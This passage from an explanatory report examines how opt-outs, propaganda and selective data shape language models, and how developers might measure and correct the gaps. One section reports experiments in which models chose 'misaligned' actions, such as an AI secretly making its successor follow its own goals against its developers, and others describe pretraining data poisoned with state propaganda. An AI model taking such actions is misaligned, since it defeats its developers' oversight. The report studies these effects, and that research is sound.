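- other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates
- a random sample of other web pages

They then gave each version standard post-training in English and asked it, in Chinese, about China's leaders and institutions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less often. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

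This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the versions differed only in the text added. It is weaker evidence about the size of any effect from opt-outs, because the researchers added a concentrated dose of one kind of text at the end of pretraining, whereas opt-outs remove some documents from a much larger mixture. The 80% also measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

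Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in both Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

Waight and colleagues then examined 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Training data could explain this, but so could other differences between languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, its supported languages and its developer's moderation rules, and that outsiders can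 hardly separate these influences.

### What texts about AI do to a model's conduct

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the texts about AI in the training data. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two actions, one "misaligned", meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own.

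| Texts about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Those normally found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Most removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added texts were synthetic and made up only about 1% of the training data. Tice and colleagues generated them to match the scenarios in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based ones. The texts about well-behaved AI improved the model's choices on both sets, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The texts about misbehaving AI had a small effect on the article-based questions and none on the textbook-based ones. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

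These results suggest that a model might behave slightly better if critics withdrew their warnings about dangerous AI. But the experiment did not test the removal of criticism alone, because the second model lost almost all discussion of AI, both favourable and critical. Many of the texts about well-behaved AI described a system considering and rejecting a harmful action. If people who write carefully about such choices opted out, later models could lose useful examples along with the warnings.

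### Propaganda and missing sources

A chatbot may repeat propaganda because someone planted it for AI systems to find, or because the chatbot has few other sources on the subject. Opt-outs by independent publishers could reduce those other sources further, even if nobody was trying to influence a model.

Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text that closely matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found it in 1.64% of all documents, but in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents about one such institution, 24 of which contain state text. If the owners of half the other 76 opted out, the share containing state text would rise to 39% without the state publishing anything new.

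Excluding official outlets would not be enough to solve this problem. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because the text had spread widely online. Reposting can keep propaganda in a corpus, just as it keeps articles from newspapers that have opted out.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they warn that governments could start to seek it. Readers cannot tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether the influence is deliberate. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 28% of responses from 11 leading models to questions about known false claims contained false information. Such a response could come from a planted article, an ordinary unreliable website or the lack of a good correction.

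Some evidence from AI citations suggests a shortage of independent news more than an excess of state media. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined AI citations in 16 countries for questions asked in the national language. AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. They cited state outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic (1.01 times) but commercial outlets much less than their traffic would suggest (0.61 times), so the imbalance came from missing citations to commercial news. Refusals and paywalls could both contribute, but the figures do not separate them from other causes. The figures also cover only the pages that AI systems cite in their answers, which may differ from the pages they were trained on.

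### What survives post-training

Post-training can change a model's expressed opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training. They found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, largely set the opinions the models expressed. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of this training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the share of neutral answers barely increased, but the share supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

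Developers usually follow this with preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this step changed the models' opinions little, because the two answers in a typical pair expressed similar values. They started from finished base models, so their study does not show how much a different pretraining corpus would have mattered.

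A preference from pretraining may also fade more during fine-tuning in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that about 40% of such an effect remained after fine-tuning in a 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The models that Tice and colleagues trained were several times larger still, and they kept some of what they had learned in pretraining. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added texts about well-behaved AI. The model with added texts about misbehaving AI had done worse or no better than the ordinary one before post-training, but it did better afterward. A shift that appears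 after pretraining can therefore persist or change direction, so the effect of opt-outs on the finished model is hard to predict.

The favourable answers about China also survived post-training. However, the post-training was in English, and the effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese, so post-training in Chinese might have removed more of it.

Even when post-training makes a model's answers neutral, the model may retain what it learned about political sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, using a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Before post-training, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Afterward, it described the policy neutrally. Across 84 prompts, the range of scores on this pattern shrank from 1.75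 to 0.40.

The pattern remained, and earlier experiments had shown that amplifying it could make the finished model produce more partisan text. Tam warns that partisan answers could return if a chatbot inferred a user's politics and catered to them. The earlier version's scores may not have the same political meaning as the later version's, because researchers had identified the pattern in the later version.

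How much of a preference remains also depends on the post-training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of answers favoured by Democrats and Republicans. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference from every copy. With DPO, a common form of preference optimization, a balanced mixture left the preference almost unchanged. Changing a strong preference with DPO took a clear majority of answers from the other side. These preferences came from fine-tuning, and ones learned in pretraining might respond differently.

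### Opt-outs from post-training data

Selective withdrawal could also affect post-training directly when developers train on their users' conversations. If supporters of one party switched off data sharing more often, the remaining conversations could overrepresent the other side.

Post-training might then exaggerate the difference. Liu and colleagues found that when models answered directly on topics covered by their training, they gave the majority view more often than it appeared in the training data. For example, if 70% of the training answers matched one group's opinions, the model gave that group's view more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still favoured the majority view. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish opt-out rates, so outsiders cannot check whether opt-outs have skewed their data.

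The example answers that developers choose could outweigh any skew caused by opt-outs. In the Olmo 3 data that Ceron and colleagues examined, political documents were rarer in supervised fine-tuning than in the main pretraining dataset, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one, compared with 1.77 to one in pretraining. If a model leans left, its developer's choice of examples may have contributed as much as the websites that opted out.

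### Comparing the values of compliant and unfiltered models

In the experiments on opinions and conduct, researchers added, removed or mixed text, but none removed pages because the owners had opted out. Fan and colleagues did remove such pages, and their compliant model became worse at resisting falsified claims, but they tested knowledge and reasoning rather than opinions.

To test this directly, researchers could give a full model and a compliant model the same post-training and ask both the same contested questions before and after it. Base models often answer opinion questions inconsistently, so testing only before post-training could miss a difference. Testing only afterwards would not show whether the models had differed before post-training.

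The form of the questions matters too. Tam notes that many studies that found a left-leaning bias made models agree or disagree with a statement, while models that can answer freely often present both sides. Two models might therefore seem equally neutral in a comparison that used only open questions, even if they would pick different sides when forced to choose.

The researchers would also need to train each model several times, since one pair could differ by chance. A gap would probably be harder to detect in English than in a language where a few independent outlets supply most of the reporting that competes with state media.

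## What developers can measure and correct in the data

Developers can count the sites that have left a corpus, but the count does not show what those sites would have contributed. To correct for their absence, developers have to learn or assume something about the missing text.

### Why the remaining data cannot reveal the distortion

*Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes the three standard classes of missing data. Suppose that some of the newspapers in a corpus opt out:

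- The data are missing completely at random if opting out has nothing to do with what a newspaper publishes or what kind of newspaper it is.
- They are missing at random if opting out depends only on things the developer can still see, such as a newspaper's size. Large newspapers may leave more often, but those that leave publish the same kind of articles as the large ones that stay.
- They are missing not at random if opting out depends on the missing content itself. For example, among newspapers of the same size, those with the most original reporting may refuse most often because they have the most to lose.

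In the last case, developers cannot detect the distortion from the remaining data. Suppose that 100 newspapers publish the same number of articles each, and 60 of them opt out. In the other 40, 30% of the articles about a new tax oppose it. The newspapers that opted out might have opposed the tax in 30% of their articles about it, or in 90%. The remaining corpus would be identical either way, so the developer could not determine which was true by analyzing it.

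Collecting more of the same data does not correct for opt-outs. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes the imprecision of a small sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from problems that remain at any sample size. Crawling the 40 newspapers more thoroughly would only give a better estimate of what those 40 publish.

Manski argues that researchers can rarely justify assuming that data are missing at random unless they ran an ideal randomized experiment. The assumption is especially doubtful for strategic opt-outs, because publishers with the most valuable text may gain the most from refusing. It is less doubtful for platform defaults. Shoptet, for example, opted out its shops regardless of what they sold.

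### Best and worst cases

A developer who cannot justify any assumption about the missing text can still calculate a range:

share in the full pool = (share in the remaining data × fraction remaining) + (share in the missing data × fraction missing)

Only the share in the missing data is unknown, and it must lie between 0% and 100%. In the tax example, the remaining newspapers contribute 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The share of all articles opposing the tax therefore lies between 12%, if none of the missing articles opposed it, and 72%, if all did. The range is always as wide as the fraction missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no method can justify a narrower range without outside information or further assumptions.

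Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose an early version of this approach in 1954, later judged the worst-case errors too large to be useful. Manski responds that researchers should accept a wide range as a sign of how little they can conclude from their data.

The range is more informative when less text is missing. Opt-outs removed 8% of the tokens from the corpus that Fan and colleagues studied. If 30% of the remaining text had some property, the share in the full corpus would be between 27.6% and 35.6%. A developer would need to repeat the calculation for each subject, because a corpus that has lost 8% of its text overall may have lost half of its text about a rare disease. The developer also needs to know what fraction is missing, and estimates based on a list of domains drawn from Common Crawl tend to be too low.

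The same idea can guide retraining, as in the cautious method that Valdrighi and colleagues tested on loans. The guaranteed limit on its error is tighter when fewer cases are missing or the ranges of possible outcomes are narrower.

### Audit samples, old crawls and records

A developer could narrow the range by asking permission to examine a random sample of the missing pages without training on them. Suppose the developer in the tax example obtains 1,000 randomly chosen articles from the 60 newspapers that left, and half of them oppose the tax. The estimate for all 100 newspapers is then 42% (12% plus half of 60%), with a margin of about 2 points either way, which narrows the range from 60 points to about 4.

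This works only if the sample is random. If the owners of a fifth of the selected articles refuse even an audit, those articles could all be on one side, which would widen the range by about 12 points. Text that a developer has already licensed is less reliable evidence, because publishers who sign licences may differ from those who don't.

Older crawls show what a site published before it blocked crawlers. A developer can use them to compare newspapers that later blocked crawlers with those that didn't. If the two groups covered earlier taxes differently, they may also cover a new tax differently. This evidence weakens as the block gets older, and it provides no direct evidence of how the blocked newspapers covered events after the block. In the European Union, a rightholder's reservation can cover automated analysis in general, so a developer may need permission even to measure old copies.

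Provenance records, which document where each item came from and what happened to it, make these comparisons possible. A useful record would contain the page's address, the date it was crawled, why it was removed and, where known, who set the opt-out signal. Without such records, a developer cannot tell pages lost to opt-outs from the far larger number that spam and quality filters remove.

### Retraining comparisons and influence estimates

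Even with a complete description of the missing text, a developer would not know how its absence changes a model. The exact test is to train the model with and without the text, as Fan and colleagues did, but comparing many sources this way takes a lot of compute. Removing 20 publishers one at a time takes 20 extra training runs. Testing publishers one at a time can also make each look unimportant. If two newspapers carry the same agency reports, removing just one changes little, even though removing both could change a lot.

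Data Shapley, a method that draws on game theory, deals with this overlap by considering every combination of sources. Fan and colleagues point out that this requires retraining the model on each combination. For 20 publishers, that means more than a million training runs.

A developer can save computing power by repeating only part of the training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by subject and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. They then compared the result with the original model, which had seen the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. Because the choice was random, the inserted documents did not differ systematically from those left out,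 but a developer cannot assume the same about data withheld through opt-outs.

The researchers then tested whether they could tell from the model which documents it was trained on. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing. A comparison model trained with a different random seed gave 92% of the original model's advantage, but individual documents still varied too much to judge reliably. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether it learned from a particular page.

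Influence estimates use calculations from the training process to approximate how a model would change if a document counted for slightly more or less, which avoids retraining the model for every source. A developer could use them to find answers that depend on only a few sites, whose opt-outs would matter most. But Fan and colleagues warn that these methods can mislead, because a change in a language model's training error does not reliably predict its performance on a task. The methods also need the text, so they cannot trace a bad answer to the absence of a page the developer never collected.

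### Giving more weight to what remains

Reweighting makes some of the remaining text count for more in training, to compensate for similar text that has gone. In the earlier example, withdrawals reduced a pool of 80 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites to 32 and about 18. A developer who knows the withdrawal rates can restore the original shares:

1. Find the fraction of each group that remains, which is 40% of the reputable sites and 90.9% of the misinformation sites.
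2. Divide 1 by each fraction to get weights of 2.5 and 1.1.
3. Multiply each group by its weight. The 32 reputable sites count as 80, and the 18 misinformation sites count as 20.

Reweighting restores each group's share of the data but not necessarily the mix of content within the group. Suppose the 80 reputable sites were 40 medical sites and 40 general news sites, and that 36 of the medical sites opted out but only 12 of the news sites did. Four medical sites and 28 news sites remain. With a weight of 2.5, they count as 10 and 70 sites, so medical sites make up 10% of the weighted pool, down from 40% before the opt-outs.

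A developer who knew about this difference could give the medical sites a weight of 10 and the news sites a weight of about 1.4. But four medical sites would then stand in for forty, and a mistake on one of them would count ten times. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 32 weighted sites would provide about as much independent information as 14 equally weighted ones. In practice, a high weight often means training the model on the same text repeatedly, which helps less each time. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports repeating some sources up to 16 times in its longer training run, and says that less repetition would probably have worked better.

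If all 40 medical sites had left, reweighting could not have made up for the loss, because there would have been no medical sites left to weight. Reweighting requires what statisticians call overlap or common support, meaning that every kind of text in the full pool also appears in the remaining data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) relies on the same condition to put an upper limit on the error from unrepresentative patient data.

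Reweighting also misses differences that the developer cannot observe or the model does not capture. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) give two examples in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*: facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and details lost when a model turns text into numbers. They calculate how badly a model could perform if such differences had a given strength. Training against this worst case gave better results on new data than ordinary adjustment. But the developer has to choose a plausible strength, and the method needs sample texts from the population of interest, which for opt-outs includes the refused pages.

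An audit sample could help here if its owners also let the developer use it to choose weights. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a small trusted dataset and adjust the weight of each training example to improve the model's results on that dataset. They tested this method on reward models, which score chatbot answers. With 155,577 human preferences for training and 6,796 trusted examples from science, mathematics and coding, it cut the error on separate test examples by 15% compared with unweighted training. It also beat three methods that select data by estimated influence.

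The calculation takes a lot of computation because it traces the effect of each weight back through training. Driss and colleagues reduce the computation by working on one segment of training at a time and by learning weights on a small model before applying them to a larger one. They have not shown that the method can repair a web corpus, and it can only reweight text that the developer has.

### Training for the worst-served group

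When people leave because a model serves them badly, the developer can change the training method instead of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed minimising the error of the worst-served group rather than the average error, without needing to know who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the minimum size of group to protect, such as 20% of users. Training then ignores examples with errors below a threshold and gives the most weight to those with the largest errors. A badly served group will have many examples above the threshold.

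In the simulation where ordinary training had almost eliminated one of two equal groups, this method kept both in the data, with accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also tested it on an autocomplete tool for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, the share of people willing to keep using the tool rose from 70% to 85%, while the share for the Standard American English tweets fell slightly. The participants were paid online workers who copied assigned tweets, and the researchers simulated the later rounds, so the test did not follow real users as they left or stayed.

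The method cannot protect a group that has almost disappeared from the data. It can also mistake spam or deliberately harmful examples for a neglected minority, because both produce large errors. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, call the method short-sighted because it finds the best model for each round separately. Their alternative looks for the best result over many rounds. In simulations it kept more people participating, but like the first method, it assumes that people leave after wrong predictions.

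That assumption does not fit an illustrator who leaves because an image generator copies her style well. If the generator got worse at copying her style after she left, robust training would tend to improve the copies again, giving her another reason to stay away. Robust training also does nothing for someone who objects to AI altogether.

### Openly licensed text

When changes to training are not enough, developers can look for a substitute for the missing text. Retrieval can supply individual facts if sites still allow it, but developers need another source of text to train on similar material.

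Developers can replace refused pages with openly licensed text. The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and old books. In a comparison of small models trained on equal amounts of text, the one trained on the Common Pile did best on two tests of school and academic knowledge, but significantly worse than models trained on ordinary web collections on three tests of everyday common sense. Its developers note that personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented in the data. Replacing refused pages with open ones can create a new selection effect, because scientists and governments license their text openly more often than hobbyists do.

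An open licence also doesn't mean that the author agreed to AI training, and the developers acknowledge that people who chose one may not have considered this use. Their collection includes answers from Stack Exchange, whose licence allows reuse, so it may contain work by programmers who protested against the OpenAI deal. Some text carries an open licence that its owner never granted, so the developers left out several well-known datasets.

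Openly licensed text is scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about 1% of the amount of text used to train Apertus.

### Paraphrased and synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. In web rephrasing, a model rewrites existing pages, for example as clear encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers. In the other, a model writes textbook-style material from scratch.

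Under a typical rephrasing prompt, reproduced in *KItCAT* (2026), the model must keep every fact, add nothing, and change the vocabulary and sentence structure. A paraphrase that follows these instructions cannot supply facts missing from the original. Rewriting the four remaining medical sites in ten different ways would avoid exact repetition, but a model trained on the results would still learn only what those four sites contained. A model that writes text from scratch can draw on whatever it learned in training, including from pages whose owners have since opted out.

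Developers can get more out of a small corpus by rephrasing its documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), training on up to 32 rewrites of each document improved a small model about as much as 48% more original text would have, after which the gains levelled off. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports the best results when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the training data, but concludes that original web text is still essential for common sense and linguistic variety.

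The main risk is that rewriting makes text more uniform. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that an ordinary model's rewrites were more predictable than human text and missed its more unusual examples. An improved method came closer to the variety of human text but did not match it. *BeyondWeb* (2025) links the diminishing returns of standard synthetic text to its lack of stylistic variety. If unusual writers opt out more often, as the Unsplash study suggests unusual photographers do, a corpus could lose variety when they leave and again when a model rewrites the remaining text.

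### Models with removable parts

Some owners might contribute if they could change their minds later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model that allows this:

1. The developer trains a model on public data and gives each owner a copy.
2. Each owner trains an additional module on their own data, while the public part stays fixed so that the modules remain compatible.
3. The developer combines the modules. A component called a router chooses which ones process each token.
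4. If an owner later refuses, the developer removes that owner's module without retraining the rest.

The researchers tested the design with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news and Reddit posts. Adding all seven modules raised the average score from the public model's 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of about 24%, although the paper's summary gives 41%. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

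The flexibility probably lowers performance. In a smaller version with three added modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a conventional model trained on the same data with about twice the computing power scored 51.5. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo and half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3.

A modular design also reduces the computation needed to measure the effect of a refusal. With seven modules, a developer could test all 128 combinations without training a new model. The results would show what each module adds to this system, which may differ from what its text would add to a model trained in the ordinary way.

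Removing a module does not remove copies of the owner's text from the public data or from another owner's module. A module can also leak the text it was trained on. FlexOlmo closely reproduced 0.7% of 10,000 mathematics documents when given their openings, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not trained on the collection. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the router also reveals a numerical average of each owner's private data, and proposes blending that average with public data.

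Owners also need considerable resources, since each module in the main experiment trained on 50 billion tokens. *FlexMoRE* (2026) shows that smaller modules can work, which would reduce the memory needed. A national library or a group of newspapers might be able to train a module, but a single illustrator could not. When an owner leaves, the model loses the knowledge in that owner's module, so the design makes refusal effective but does not correct the gap that refusal creates.

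### Rebuilding what people have refused

Some of these substitutes could undermine the refusals they are meant to respect. If a newspaper refuses AI training and a developer then trains on a paraphrase of an old copy, the newspaper has gained little by refusing. Critics call this laundering. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) proposes detecting it by rewriting an owner's text in different styles and testing whether the suspected model appears to have trained on any of the versions.

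*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues that copyright claims depend on evidence of copying, which synthetic training data can hide. For models trained on the output of other models, it proposes adapting the American "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which courts can exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search.

The main reply is that copyright does not cover facts. A model can learn about a drug's dangerous side effect from doctors and regulators, even if a newspaper reported it first. If one publisher's opt-out covered every later account of the side effect, it would override the choices of people who wanted to share the information, and patients could get worse answers.

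This reply justifies learning from an independent account better than it justifies paraphrasing the refused article. To paraphrase the article, the developer has to copy and process it, which a valid reservation under European law may forbid. American law can also treat how a developer obtained a text separately from how it uses the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* a US court found AI training highly transformative, but the company still faced liability for obtaining pirated books. Synthetic text raises a further problem, because most commercial AI providers forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models.

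People also withhold more than facts. A poem or drawing has little value apart from its expression, so the reply gives less support for rebuilding such works. Even for news, a publisher may care more about losing readers than about who owns the wording, and a chatbot that learned its facts only from paraphrases can still replace a visit to the publisher's site.

If a publisher opts out an article about a drug's side effect, a developer can respect that choice and still inform users by training the model on a regulator's warning about the side effect instead of a rewritten copy of the article. If no independent account exists, the model will lack the information, which may be what the publisher intended.

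## Licences and payment as a way to keep people contributing

Reweighting and substitute text deal with gaps that people have already left in the data. Developers can also try to prevent gaps by paying contributors. Payment can influence only people who chose to refuse and would change their minds for money, which excludes shops that were opted out by default and many people who refuse for privacy reasons.

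Most of what economists know about the effects of payment comes from models of how people would behave under stated assumptions. The deals of 2025 and 2026 show who receives money, but not whether it prevented any opt-outs.

### What one creator can gain by refusing

Consider an illustrator deciding whether to let a company train an image generator on her drawings. She gains by agreeing if

payment + value of exposure > sales lost because her drawings improve the generator

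An artist gains from licensing her drawings if the payment, plus any sales that a credit brings her, exceeds the sales she would save by refusing. Suppose a generator trained on similar artists' drawings already costs her $5,000 a year in lost sales, and adding her own drawings would raise this to $5,200. Refusing saves her only $200 a year, so she does better by accepting any annual payment above that, even though AI will still cost her thousands.

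If a thousand illustrators are in the same position, the company can pay them one by one to keep contributing for a little over $200,000 in total. If they all refused together, and nobody else's drawings could replace theirs, the illustrators would save $5.2 million in total. Each has little bargaining power because the company can use the others' work instead. An artist whose style nobody else shares could demand more.

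*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) makes a similar point about lawsuits, arguing that individual creators lack the leverage to change how companies collect data. It suggests that creators and publishers act together, perhaps through a body such as the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, to demand that companies remove their work from existing datasets and pay for future use. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) also supports collective bargaining.

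### Why small payments can win over many creators

Keinan and Ben-Porat express the illustrator's problem as a formula. In their model, a platform's AI competes with creators for attention. The platform pays creators a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue, divided according to how much each contributes. A creator does best by sharing all her work if ρ is greater than

x / (X + αS)

and by sharing nothing if ρ is smaller. Here x measures her own work, X measures all creators' work including hers, and S measures the work that others have already shared. The number α describes how efficiently the AI turns shared work into competing content.

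Suppose 20 creators produce equal amounts of work, α is 0.5 and the platform offers 6% of its AI revenue. Before anyone shares, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so the offer persuades the first creator to share. The threshold falls with each new participant, reaching 3.4% for the last creator. Once everyone shares, a third of the audience's attention goes to the AI, and each creator earns 31% less than if nobody had shared, even after the payments. A creator who withdrew alone would earn even less. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

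A creator who supplied half of all the work would demand 50% of the AI revenue at first, and 40% once everyone else had shared their work. A single rate that attracts small creators may therefore fail to attract a large one.

A platform that pays a low rate can also get permission to use existing work without giving people much reason to make more. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the total quality of human work rises with the fraction that the platform pays, assuming identical creators with a standard type of cost.

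### When the developer can buy a substitute

A developer may also be able to replace a publisher's data by hiring experts. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the publisher could then even be willing to pay the developer to use the publisher's data.

In the paper's example, the whole audience is worth 1 to the company that attracts it. If the publisher shares nothing, the developer can pay experts 0.32 for a complete replacement for the publisher's data and take every reader. If the publisher shares 68% of its data, the developer no longer gains by hiring experts, and the publisher keeps 32% of the readers. After paying the developer 0.068 to take the data, the publisher has 0.252, compared with nothing if it hadn't shared.

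The example assumes that experts can completely replace the publisher's data, though Taitler and colleagues also analyse cases where they can replace only part of it. Few publishers are likely to face such an extreme choice, but the example shows that a publisher may gain nothing by refusing when there is a good substitute for its data.

A developer's bargaining position also depends on what it may do without a licence, since it has less reason to pay if it expects to win in court. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Anthropic ruling on pirated books with another American ruling from 2025. In that case, the court allowed Meta's training on pirated books but noted that better evidence from the writers who sued could have changed the result.

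### Why payment may discourage original work

Dai and colleagues then consider a case where creators have firm rights but only one AI company is buying. In their model, a creator chooses her effort, h. More effort makes her work more accurate but costs her ch²/2, where c is a fixed number. Each extra unit of effort therefore costs more than the last.

Suppose the creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the company. Everyone combined does best if she continues until another unit would cost her 1, which happens at h = 1/c. But to get more effort, the company has to raise the price of every unit, not just the last. Its profit is h − ch², which is highest at h = 1/(2c), so the creator puts in half the ideal effort.

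Creators whose work closely resembles other people's come closer to the ideal level of effort. In a very large market of such creators, each puts in about 79% of it. The ideal is already low because another report of the same story adds little, and the company saves little by reducing effort further. Dai and colleagues call the larger shortfall among original creators the "originality penalty". Original creators do not necessarily receive a lower rate, but their pay falls further short of what would bring out their best work.

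Over time, the company may pay everyone the same rate because it cannot tell which work is original. Original creators with better opportunities elsewhere may then leave, while others use AI to produce increasingly similar work. If all the original creators left, the model's accuracy would reach a limit, and more of this similar work would not raise it further. Payment might therefore not prevent the kind of narrowing that followed the Unsplash release.

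Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays them according to what they add. In their model, this solves the problem, but only because the intermediary knows each person's contribution and has no interests of its own.

### Contributors who work for free

People who answer questions on a programming forum do not lose sales to AI, so they have different reasons for continuing or stopping. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, assumes that they write for reputation or enjoyment, and because they want the answer to be public. Each may also wait for someone else to write it. Once AI handles the easy questions, fewer people can answer those that remain, so someone who waits is less likely to get an answer. People therefore take on somewhat harder questions, and Gans concludes that AI is unlikely to exhaust the supply of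 contributions it learns from.

The conclusion is more encouraging about the overall supply of answers than about the supply written by people. With one set of invented values in Gans's equations, people answer questions up to 18 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. If AI then handles everything up to 10, people answer questions from 10 to 24. The total range grows from 18 points to 24, but the human part shrinks from 18 to 14. This resembles Stack Overflow, where the number of questions has fallen sharply and advanced questions make up a much larger share of those still asked.

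Gans also notes that contributions could fall if people dislike giving their work to commercial AI companies, or if the forum loses too much advertising income to survive. AI companies could pay for answers, but payment has a limited effect in Gans's model because each contributor knows that it also encourages the others, which is another reason to wait for them to answer.

### When payment costs creators their customers

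Payment can keep creators' work in the training data while AI takes their customers. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells the work of two creators, one of higher quality than the other, along with images from an AI trained on both. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for AI images. A creator's income before costs is

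V = α(D × P + k × D_AI × P_AI)

where D is the number of customers who buy her work, P is its price, and D_AI and P_AI are the same figures for AI images. The number α is the fraction of revenue that the platform passes on. If the platform pays for training data, k is ½ when both creators contribute, 1 when she alone contributes and 0 when she opts out. If it doesn't pay, k is always 0, and creators must allow training to stay on the platform.

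The result follows in four steps:

1. Without payment for training, the lower-quality creator earns money only from sales. If sales do not cover her costs, she leaves and takes her training data with her. To keep the data, the platform prices creators' work low enough for her to find customers.
2. With payment, her share of the AI revenue covers her costs even if she sells nothing.
3. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' work, and more customers choose AI.
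4. She stays anyway, because opting out would cost her the AI income without bringing her customers back.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with invented values, including an α of 30%. Scaled to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars, their formulas give these results:

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | $55.00 | $55.00 |
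| Customers of the lower-quality creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the higher-quality creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who choose AI | 602 | 925 |
| Lower-quality creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Higher-quality creator's income | $3,675 | $9,038 |

The AI is equally good in both cases. Both creators earn more with payment, but customers are worse off because human work costs more. The platform's profit falls by about 9% in this example, so the platform would pay them only if the law required it.

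The model assumes that the platform loses a creator's data when she leaves, as it might when a licence expires or when the AI needs new work. If the platform could keep using her old work forever, it would have less reason to protect her sales, even if it paid her nothing. AI takes fewer sales from creators if customers find it hard to get the image they want from it. If payment depends on how much each creator improves the AI, someone who adds little may not earn enough to stay.

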